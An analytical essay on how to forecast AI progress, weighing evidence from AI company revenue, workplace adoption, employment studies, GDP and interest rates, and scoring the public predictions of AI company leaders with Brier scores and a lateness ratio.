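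Epoch AI put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Its total of $30.4 billion a year later also includes xAI, but this makes little difference to the growth rate. Counting xAI only at the end gives growth of 4.8 times in 2025. Without xAI, growth was about 4.5 times, since OpenAI ended the year at about $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate*, and Anthropic at $9 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) also leaves out xAI and finds that the other two companies went from about $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Todd says they reached $100 billion in July.

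Growth has since slowed from a very high rate. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. It was $65 billion at the end of July, and *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts it at about $81 billion three months later. A year at that pace would multiply revenue by 2.4. OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, roughly where it had been two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Growth over such short periods is noisy. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a sharp rise within a single month, in the same filing that warns of slower growth ahead.

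OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn shows that revenue and capability can diverge. People familiar with the company mostly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, yet GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI also didn't release GPT-6.2 until November, so its reception can't explain why revenue was flat in October.

Revenue depends on prices, advertising and competition as well as capability. OpenAI cut the prices of some models in 2026, so its revenue growth understates the growth in use. If the average price halves while revenue triples, customers are using six times as much. Advertising in ChatGPT now brings in $3 billion a year, which depends more on the size of the audience than on the model's capability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic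 in 2025, and part of Anthropic's later growth came from overtaking OpenAI. Adding the two companies' revenues together removes most of that effect.

The hardest task, according to You and Bye, is separating progress from diffusion, the spread of existing abilities to new customers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then fell to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have caused a similar burst after Claude Opus 4.5 crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025. Revenue broken down by model would help separate the two, because sales of an old model can grow only through diffusion or heavier use.

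You and Bye calculate that if revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. They don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but it means that either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy. Erdil's benchmark for automating remote work is $20 trillion a year. Starting from $131 billion, the sum of the two latest figures, revenue would reach that benchmark in 4.6 years if it tripled annually, 7.3 if it doubled and 12.4 if it grew by half. The growth rate over the next two years therefore matters much more than the current level.

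Anthropic has already bet heavily on the higher rates. Its filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about 11 times its run rate. These commitments are good evidence of the company's confidence, but they don't guarantee customer demand.

Revenue can help forecasters distinguish the fast hypothesis from the gap hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that combined revenue above $300 billion by August 2027 has a 60% chance under the fast hypothesis and a 25% chance under the gap hypothesis. Reaching that level would multiply the odds of fast over gap by 2.4. Forecasters have underestimated combined revenue before, so the 25% may be too low, which would weaken the update.

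### Adoption

Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of all work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4%. This is the share of tasks, not of workers who use AI, and it has no clear threshold for how much help counts. Asking a chatbot to fix one sentence in a report and having it write the report could both count as one assisted task.

Surveys of workers give much larger numbers. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a PwC survey from August 2026 in which 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often. The two kinds of figure are compatible because workers may use AI for only a small part of their work. If half of all workers use AI, each for a tenth of their tasks, AI assists with only 5% of the work, and treating the share of workers as the share of work would overstate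 AI's reach tenfold.

Token counts can also overstate adoption. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses about two quadrillion tokens of real AI use, more than half of them from agents. An agent can spend hours generating tokens on one task, so total tokens can rise sharply while the number of tasks people give to AI barely changes.

### Jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend implied. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer workers rather than laying them off.

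The 1.5 million is a shortfall against a trend line, about 4.5% of the jobs the trend implied, and it doesn't show what caused the shortfall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Timing also counts against AI as the main explanation. The core white-collar sectors began losing jobs in late 2022, according to Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), about when ChatGPT appeared and three years before agents could do much office work. AI could still have deepened the shortfall later. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, and it hardly changed elsewhere.

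Comparing occupations gives better evidence of whether AI is affecting employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records for millions of US workers through June 2026. They find no widespread job displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 13% a year earlier, and there is no similar gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers remains after excluding technology firms and adjusting for exposure to interest rates, which is evidence against two of the rival explanations. But it shrinks after adjusting for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the results as descriptive, not causal.

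The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, though it is also easy to misread as jobs lost. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose 10% in the rest. A young person who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second. If each group employs 100 people and five move from the first to the second, everyone still has a job, but employment in the first group is now almost 10% lower than in the second.

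This may be why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment. Because unemployment among new graduates always peaks in summer, they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four, and then compared new graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Neither comparison showed a significant rise. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. The two studies don't contradict each other, because unemployment figures can miss graduates who settle for worse work.

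Tsyvinski tries to measure companies' exposure to AI agents by how closely their share prices move with the weekly amount of work that people give to agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which made agents much more capable, the six-month difference was 4.7%. The declines were concentrated in non-senior jobs, and general AI use had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for agent use. This is the best evidence of the three that agents in particular affect hiring. But investors may have marked down companies that were going to shrink anyway, and fewer job postings don't always mean fewer jobs.

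Job postings can fall before AI does any of the work. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) warns that companies may change their hiring plans in anticipation of AI or only after adopting it. Its data show both possibilities. Demand for new employees in the occupations most exposed to AI had dropped 36% relative to the least exposed since November 2022, while headcount rose 27% at companies that had successfully adopted AI, though growing companies may be better at adopting it. Companies' expectations can also be wrong. In the McKinsey surveys that Rike and Buchanan cite, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and a year later 14% said it had.

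AI has had little visible effect on employment across the whole economy so far. *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found no link between occupations' exposure to AI and their employment or unemployment in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations is changing slightly faster than in some earlier periods, but the acceleration began before AI was widely used. These studies justify moderately raising the probability that AI is reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but barely raising the probability that mass unemployment has begun.

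### No visible effect on GDP

The writer Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Their absence may seem to show that AI's capability is overstated.

Competition is the best reason to treat job replacement as a signal of what AI can do. A company that could replace a $100,000 employee with a $5,000 subscription would do it, and its rivals would have to follow. Customers don't need to build anything to use AI, and an enormous number of people already have it. If AI isn't replacing many workers, perhaps it can't do their jobs, even if it scores well on tests.

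*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. New methods can arrive quickly, but turning them into reliable products, persuading people to use them and reorganising work around them each take longer, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to spread over decades. Their view is a version of the gap hypothesis that also explains why the gap exists. It can hold even if the test scores are accurate, as long as they measure something different from what an organisation can safely hand over to AI.

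The reply from adoption lags is partly arithmetic. A rough formula for AI's effect on output per hour is:

productivity gain ≈ share of work that AI assists × share of time saved on that work

If AI assists with 5.7% of work and saves, say, a quarter of the time on it, productivity rises by 1.4%. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is about half a percentage point a year. Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* quotes the economist Jason Furman's estimate that US output per hour has grown by about 2.8% a year since 2023. Nobody could confidently separate AI's contribution from that total, and AI probably assisted with too little work in 2023 to explain much of the early growth.

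The absence of a large effect on GDP barely helps distinguish overstated AI capability from slow adoption. Todd, who expected fast progress, agreed with most forecasters that there would be no large effect on GDP or employment by now. If the chance of seeing no large effect were 97% when capability is overstated and 90% when adoption is slow, the likelihood ratio would be 1.08 in favor of overstated capability.

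However, slow adoption can explain any disappointing result unless forecasters set a deadline for gains to appear. Output per worker in places where AI already assists with a large share of the work would separate the two explanations. At a 40% share and the same time saving, output per worker would rise by 10%, which would be easy to detect. If capability is overstated, people will lose most of the savings to checking and repairing AI's work, and output per worker will be about the same as elsewhere. Suppose a 10% gain within two years of full adoption has a 60% chance if the problem is slow adoption and a 10% chance if capability is overstated. Finding that gain would then multiply the odds in favor of slow adoption by six. Revelio's 27% rise in headcount can't distinguish between the explanations, since it measures neither output nor what the companies would have done without AI. A large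 employer that introduced AI office by office, in random order, could provide much better evidence.

That test would show whether AI is useful, but not how soon its effects will spread. To estimate that, a forecaster should watch the share of work done with AI assistance. Todd's forecast of 12% by 2027 implies that the share will double in about two years. If it kept doubling at that rate, AI would assist with half of all work by about 2032, far sooner than the history of electricity would suggest.

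### Interest rates and share prices

Investors can act on their expectations about AI before its effects show up in data on revenue, adoption or jobs. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

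A simplified calculation gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the chance that, before a bond pays out in *T* years, AI has made its owner either so rich that the money hardly matters or dead. The bond's price should fall by the proportion *p*, which raises its yield:

rise in annual yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) / T

A 50% chance of transformative AI adds about 2.3 percentage points to the interest rate on a 30-year bond, which would be hard to overlook. A 10% chance adds only 0.35 points, which changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but poor evidence that they have dismissed it.

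*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) relies too heavily on low real interest rates. It says that the rates in May 2023, 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for 30 years, were incompatible with AGI in the next two decades. The one-year rate depends on what people expect in the coming year, so it has almost no bearing on 2043. A 20% chance of AGI within 30 years would have added about 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and the 1.6% could already have included that increase. The essay is more cautious about using share prices as evidence, because AI could enrich some companies, ruin others and lead governments to seize the profits.

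Later studies look at how bond yields change around model releases, which removes some of the slower influences on yields. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US yields tended to fall after major releases in 2023 and 2024, the opposite of what rising expectations of transformative AI should produce. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) applies the method to open and closed models separately and compares the changes with those around placebo dates. A fall in yields is hard to interpret, because an impressive release can still disappoint investors who expected more, and people worried about their jobs may save more.

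Share prices of AI companies reflect competition, costs and investor mood as well as capability. Soon after Anthropic went public, its shares fell below their listing price and then rose to 45% above it, all within about two weeks. Beliefs about AI's long-run capability are very unlikely to have changed that much in that time. Comparisons between companies, like Tsyvinski's, remove some of the effect of general mood and give a prediction that can later be checked against job postings.

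## Scoring the public predictions of company leaders

Company leaders see things that investors don't, such as unreleased models, internal research data and customers' plans, so their predictions could be a useful leading indicator. But they also have products and shares to sell, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. A record of how their past predictions turned out helps a forecaster decide how seriously to take the next one, provided its compiler used the same procedure for hits and misses.

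### From a remark to a question with an answer

The first step is to collect every dated prediction a leader made in a chosen period, including the dull ones, because famous predictions are mostly bold and bold predictions fail more often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is best known for saying that AI would soon write 90% of code. In 2023, he made a less famous prediction to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in three years there would be systems that were hard to tell from a generally well-educated human over an hour's conversation. Patel told him he had been right in their February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Neither of the two public scorecards discussed below includes that prediction.

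The next step is to find the original words, because news coverage can present a possibility as a certainty. Amodei made the coding prediction on 10 March 2025, and the transcript is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Entrepreneur reported that AI "will" write every line within a year, although the same article quotes the "may". Fortune (2025) kept the "may" in its text but dropped it from a photo caption.

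The scorer then writes resolution criteria, which must specify what counts, where, by what date and on whose evidence. If the wording allows both a strict and a charitable reading, it is best to write down and score both. The scorer usually already knows the outcome of an old prediction, so someone who doesn't should write the criteria from the quotation alone.

The evidence used to resolve a prediction should describe the world at the deadline. A leader's later statement that the prediction came true is weak evidence, because the leader has an interest in the answer.

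### Brier and logarithmic scores

Two scoring rules are common. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −log₂( probability given to the actual outcome )

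Lower is better for both scores. The logarithmic score is measured in bits, and a forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of 50% scores one bit.

| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Bits, if it happens | Bits, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

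Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%. Saying 90% to sound more confident raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30.

The rules differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. The penalty for a failed forecast is 6.6 bits at 99% and infinite at 100%. That is sensible when people state their own probabilities. The Brier score is safer for remarks made on a stage, because the scorer has to guess the probability, and the logarithmic score would depend heavily on whether the guess was 95% or 99%.

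### When the leader gave no probability

Leaders seldom give probabilities, so scorers have to estimate them, and a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. As a rough convention, "will" might mean 80% to 95%, "likely" or "probably" 60% to 80%, and "may" 20% to 50%. The Brier penalty for a miss is 0.64 if the leader meant 80% and 0.25 if the leader meant 50%. If a conclusion about a leader's record holds at both ends of the range, the choice of probability within it matters little.

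The form of a prediction sometimes indicates the speaker's confidence better than the verb does. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, starts with Amodei's window of three to six months. If he thought the middle of the window, 4.5 months, was as likely to be too early as too late, he presumably put the chance of the prediction coming true within six months somewhat above 50%. Redwood Research estimates that he put it at about 65%.

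A score also needs a baseline. The simplest is to say 50% every time, which earns 0.25 on every question. Suppose a leader makes five predictions at 80% and three come true. The average score is (3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/5 = 0.28, slightly worse than the baseline. If four come true, the average is 0.16, much better than the baseline. A single prediction can change whether the leader beats the baseline, so five are too few to judge anyone by. They are even weaker evidence if they all depend on whether AI progresses quickly, because they will tend to succeed or fail together.

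A coin-flipper is also too easy to beat when the question is whether something dramatic will happen within months, and an informed sceptic is a harder test. Redwood Research, which had expected Amodei's prediction to fail, estimated that it would have beaten him by a little over one bit. At 65%, Amodei's miss carries a penalty of about 1.5 bits. On the plain question of whether it would happen within six months, a critic who put 70% on "no" would have beaten him by one bit.

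### The lateness ratio

Neither score distinguishes a prediction that came true a month late from one that never came true. The lateness ratio does:

lateness ratio = actual time ÷ predicted time

Both times start on the day of the prediction. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as the leader said.

The main flaw is that a prediction that has not yet come true has no ratio. Averaging only the predictions that have come true makes leaders' timing look more accurate than it is. Suppose a leader made five predictions for events 12 months away. Three happened after 12, 18 and 24 months, and two still have not happened after 36. The average ratio of the first three is 1.5. The other two already have ratios of at least 3, so the median of all five is 2. The median works as long as more than half of the predictions have come true.

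The ratio also exaggerates errors in short forecasts. If an event comes a year late, the ratio is 5 if the leader predicted it would take three months and 1.33 if the leader predicted three years. Multiplying a leader's long-range forecast by the ratio from a short-range one would therefore be a mistake.

### Amodei's 90%

On the strict reading, Amodei's prediction covers all code everywhere, and it clearly failed. He was speaking about programming in general and did not mention his own company, and Fortune took him to mean "all the code produced". Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the share of its code generated by AI at about 30% in April 2025, and that Salesforce gave a similar figure. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by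 US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries. None of these figures is from September 2025, but they are too far below 90% for the dates to matter. The prediction's Brier score is 0.25 to 0.64, or 0.42 at Redwood Research's probability of 65%.

The charitable reading is that the prediction covers only Anthropic's code. Amodei introduced it with "what we are finding", which gives this reading some support, and he has since read it this way himself. In October 2025 he told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly.

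Redwood Research, which had also talked to Anthropic staff, thought that only a minority of teams were at 90% and that the company's average was much lower. A fuller record has since appeared. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) describes the latest part of it, the prospectus that Anthropic filed before going public.

| Month | Share of Anthropic's code | What the figure covers | Source |
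|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, an outside estimate | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70 to 90% | The whole company, according to a spokesperson | Nolan |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the company's code | Infobae |

The prediction therefore failed on the charitable reading too. When the six months ended in September 2025, Amodei himself put the share at "70, 80, 90%", which mostly falls short of his target.

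The earliest documented company-wide figure above 90% is from September 2026, 18 months after the prediction. The lateness ratio is therefore 3 if we divide by six months and 6 if we divide by three. These are upper limits, because Anthropic may have passed 90% some months before it published a figure. If AI still writes less than 90% of all the world's code in December 2026, the ratio on the strict reading is at least 3.5 and still rising.

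Misremembering when a prediction was made can make it look on time when it was late. In the February 2026 interview, Amodei said he had made this one "eight or nine months ago", but it had been eleven. By his dating, the six months would have ended in November or December 2025 rather than September, and Anthropic's share was higher by then.

### What "written by AI" counts

AI's share of code depends on which code you count. Redwood Research counted code that engineers merge into a shared codebase. It thought that including all useful code, such as single-use scripts, would bring the October 2025 share closer to 90% than to 50%. Anthropic confirms that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code.

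The May figure is stricter in two ways. Anthropic's system for tracing lines to Claude misses some, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include code generated by other software. Suppose that of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, other software generated 10 and people typed 8. Claude wrote 82% of the total, but 91% of the lines written by either Claude or a person. Anthropic may therefore have met the charitable reading by May, which would lower the lateness ratio to between 2.3 and 4.7.

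The September figure is harder to interpret. Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't state how much of Claude's code reaches production without human corrections. Anthropic warns that outsiders have not verified several of its operating figures.

Growth in the volume of code can also raise Claude's share without reducing how much engineers type. If an engineer types as much as before and Claude adds nine lines for each of the engineer's, Claude's share is 90%. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If they still typed as much by hand as in 2024, that would be only about 2% of the total. At this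 volume, a 90% share is easy to reach even if engineers type more than they used to.

Amodei now rightly calls the 90% "a very weak criterion". He lists harder ones: AI writing all the lines, then doing 90% of software engineers' whole tasks, then all of today's tasks, and finally cutting demand for engineers by 90%. Anthropic's other published measures also show how little the share of code captures. Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it did none of the measured work fully autonomously. But the weak criterion doesn't excuse the miss, since an easy target should have been easier to predict.

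The second half of Amodei's prediction, that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026, also failed. Boris Cherny, who runs the coding product Claude Code, said in January that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, but the company's spokesperson said 70 to 90%, and in May the company said "over 80%". Because Amodei said "may", the penalty for the miss is only 0.04 to 0.25. It would have been 0.64 to 0.90 for Entrepreneur's version, which used "will".

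### Altman, Musk and Schmidt

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard by AI Forecast Ledger, lists a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" and marks it as missed. That verdict is right if joining the workforce means doing a job the way an employee does, which agents still struggled to do in late 2026. But the forecast came true in December 2025 if it meant only that some agents would do work that companies would otherwise have paid people to do. That month, programmers began letting Claude Opus 4.5 build software unattended for hours. This charitable reading sets a fairly low bar, but a reasonable person could have meant it.

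Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". On a strict reading, an AI system had to match the best human at every mental task by the end of 2025. No system could, and the best one failed more than a quarter of the simple computer chores in OSWorld. On the most charitable reading, AI had to beat any one person at most tests of knowledge, but chatbots could arguably do that when Musk spoke, so it would hardly have been a prediction. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, rates Musk's forecast as "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The lateness ratio is at least 1.5 so far, whichever month of 2024 he said it in.

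Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. His prediction looked wrong until May 2026, when an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, and other major results followed. On a charitable reading, a system that produces such results is a world-class mathematician. A stricter reading would also require it to choose worthwhile problems, build theories and explain them to others, as leading mathematicians do.

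On a charitable reading, whether Schmidt's prediction came true in time depends on the month he made it. A prediction made in January 2025 would have expired four months before the unit distance result, while one made that summer would have come true with a little time to spare. The lateness ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.4, so a scorecard that gives only the year can't show whether he was right.

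| Prediction | Imputed probability | Strict reading | Charitable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% of code within six months | 0.5 to 0.8 | Missed, 0.25 to 0.64 | Missed, 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Missed, 0.25 to 0.64 | Met, 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Missed, 0.36 to 0.64 | Too easy to score |
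| Schmidt: AI mathematicians within a year | 0.6 to 0.8 | Missed, 0.36 to 0.64 | Met if he spoke after May 2025, 0.04 to 0.16 |

All four missed on the strict reading. On the charitable reading, Altman did well and Schmidt probably did too. For both of them, the score depends more on the choice of reading than on the probability the scorer assumes they had in mind, such as whether Altman meant 60% or 70%.

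### Entry-level jobs

The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* quotes Altman as "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level white-collar jobs. He had expected AI to eliminate more of them by now. He gave no number, so nobody else could have resolved the forecast. It seems fair to take his word and record a miss, with a penalty of 0.25 to 0.64. He deserves some credit for the admission, but it was also convenient, because predictions of mass unemployment had become unpopular and his company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

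Amodei made a more specific forecast in 2025, when he said that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. The Decoder's article omits "entry-level" and reports that he said half of all white-collar jobs were at risk, which is a much larger claim. Nothing close to either has happened, although young workers in the most exposed occupations do seem to be doing worse in the job market. But "could" suggests a low probability and "soon" sets no deadline, so a scorer relying on this report should leave the forecast open and check Amodei's original statement for a firmer date.

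Amodei's emphasis has changed since March 2025, but his forecast may not have. He now describes automation as a multiplier: if AI does 90% of a job, people concentrate on the remaining 10% and get ten times as much done. The Decoder presents this as a retreat, but he said much the same in the March 2025 interview in which he made the 90% prediction. He expected programmers to become more productive as long as AI could not do some small parts of their work, and he expected AI to take over those parts eventually. The multiplier is also compatible with heavy job losses, because a company whose staff become ten times as productive needs fewer of them unless it can sell ten times as much.

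### Forecasts that are still open

Several of the leaders' most important forecasts are not due yet. Most of the ones below come from *2025 in AI predictions* or the interview with Patel. The last comes from a November 2026 video for investors, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

| Who and when | Forecast | Confidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
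| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything" | "For sure" | End of 2026 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | "We expect" | Early 2027 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | AI does software engineering from end to end | Close to certain | February 2028 |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI during the current US presidential term | "Probably" | January 2029 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | About 50% | February 2029 |
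| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI that invents major scientific hypotheses | "Probably" | 2030 |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics of the past" | "I think" | November 2036 |

Musk's prediction has less than four weeks left. In late 2026 the best models still could not meet the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees, so the prediction will almost certainly fail. "For sure" has to mean a probability of at least 99%, so a failure would give the prediction a Brier score of at least 0.98.

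Amodei's window of 2026 to 2027 matters most, because Anthropic adopted it as an official position and told governments to plan for it. The company's description of powerful AI has four parts. The first is Nobel-level ability, and the others are that the system can use every interface available to someone doing digital work, reason by itself through tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. A strict scorer would require all four, while a lenient one might accept the first three. "Early 2027" also needs a cutoff date, and 31 March is the natural choice. Anyone planning to score the forecast should record the required parts and the cutoff date now.

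Amodei also told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it. This test is less precise than Anthropic's list but harder to dispute afterwards. If people are still debating in April 2027 whether powerful AI has arrived, then it has not arrived by Amodei's test.

It is harder to tell how confident he is. In the February 2026 interview he called his guess of 2026, "maybe 2027", a hunch, and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. He gave about 50/50 odds of powerful AI within one to three years and 90% odds within ten, which he later put at 95 to 99%. Eleven months earlier he had been 70 or 80% confident that it would arrive in two, three or maybe four years. Both the one-to-three-year range and the earlier one end in early 2029, so taken literally, his probability for that date fell from about 75% to 50% during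 a year in which AI advanced quickly. More likely he was speaking loosely both times. Scorers should still record both forecasts, because if powerful AI has not arrived by early 2029, his squared error will be 0.25 on the 2026 forecast and up to 0.64 on the earlier one.

Less prominent forecasts are also worth tracking. In February, Amodei guessed that Anthropic's revenue growth, which had been tenfold a year, would slow "somewhat" in 2026 but remain fast. If the company's run rate keeps growing at the pace of the three months to October, it will end the year at about $94 billion. That is just over ten times where it started, so his guess may prove slightly too pessimistic.

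### Why public scorecards disagree

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 12 forecasts and counted one as correct. *2025 in AI predictions* also finds that most of the forecasts it could evaluate had overestimated AI. Todd compared surveys and other numerical forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. These findings are compatible because each source collected different predictions.

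The ledger logs what it calls "the loudest" predictions. Suppose leaders make 100 predictions, of which 80 are moderate and 20 are bold, and that 60 of the moderate ones and four of the bold ones come true. A list of all 100 would show a success rate of 64%, and a list of the bold ones 20%, which happens to be the ledger's rate. If the ledger's five forecasters had each been 80% sure, the chance of one hit or fewer would have been under 1%. That would be strong evidence of overconfidence if the ledger were a random sample of their forecasts, but not when it lists only the loudest. *2025 in AI predictions* has the same problem, and acknowledges that people who make notable forecasts about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

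Deadlines also affect which forecasts a scorecard has settled. Predictions for the next few months come due first and tend to be the most aggressive, which lowers the early success rate. A prediction that something will happen by 2029 can be confirmed early but can't fail until 2029, which raises the rate. Five settled forecasts are too few to show which effect is stronger.

Predictions that turn out to be too cautious are especially easy to miss. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI began settling well-known open problems in mathematics in the spring of 2026, so at least in that field the more significant discoveries came about two years early. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the forecast among those for 2028, so it would not be due for evaluation for years, and the ledger doesn't list it.

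The rest of the disagreement is about wording. Amodei says his coding prediction came true "at least at some places". *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "false in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines of code is not a relevant measure. That is a good reason to ignore the prediction, but it doesn't make the prediction false, because Amodei was predicting lines of code. The ledger and Redwood Research also reject the prediction. Redwood Research's verdict is the most convincing of the three because it uses the measure Amodei chose and the reading most favourable to him.

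The ledger's entry on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, tests a different claim from the one he made. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The ledger's criterion is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It marks the forecast as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Separate checks by two AI models supported this verdict. But the number of radiologists doesn't measure whether AI reads scans better than they do. Hinton was clearly wrong to advise against training more radiologists, but testing his claim about deep learning would require comparing the accuracy of radiologists and AI systems on the same scans in 2021.

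## How much weight to give leaders, experts and forecasters

A handful of predictions isn't enough to judge a leader by. Surveys help because they put the same questions to hundreds of people, which lets a forecaster compare AI researchers with the public and with superforecasters, people who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events. The surveys below don't report leaders as a separate group, so a forecaster has to rely on leaders' public remarks to compare them with the others.

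### What the surveys got wrong

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

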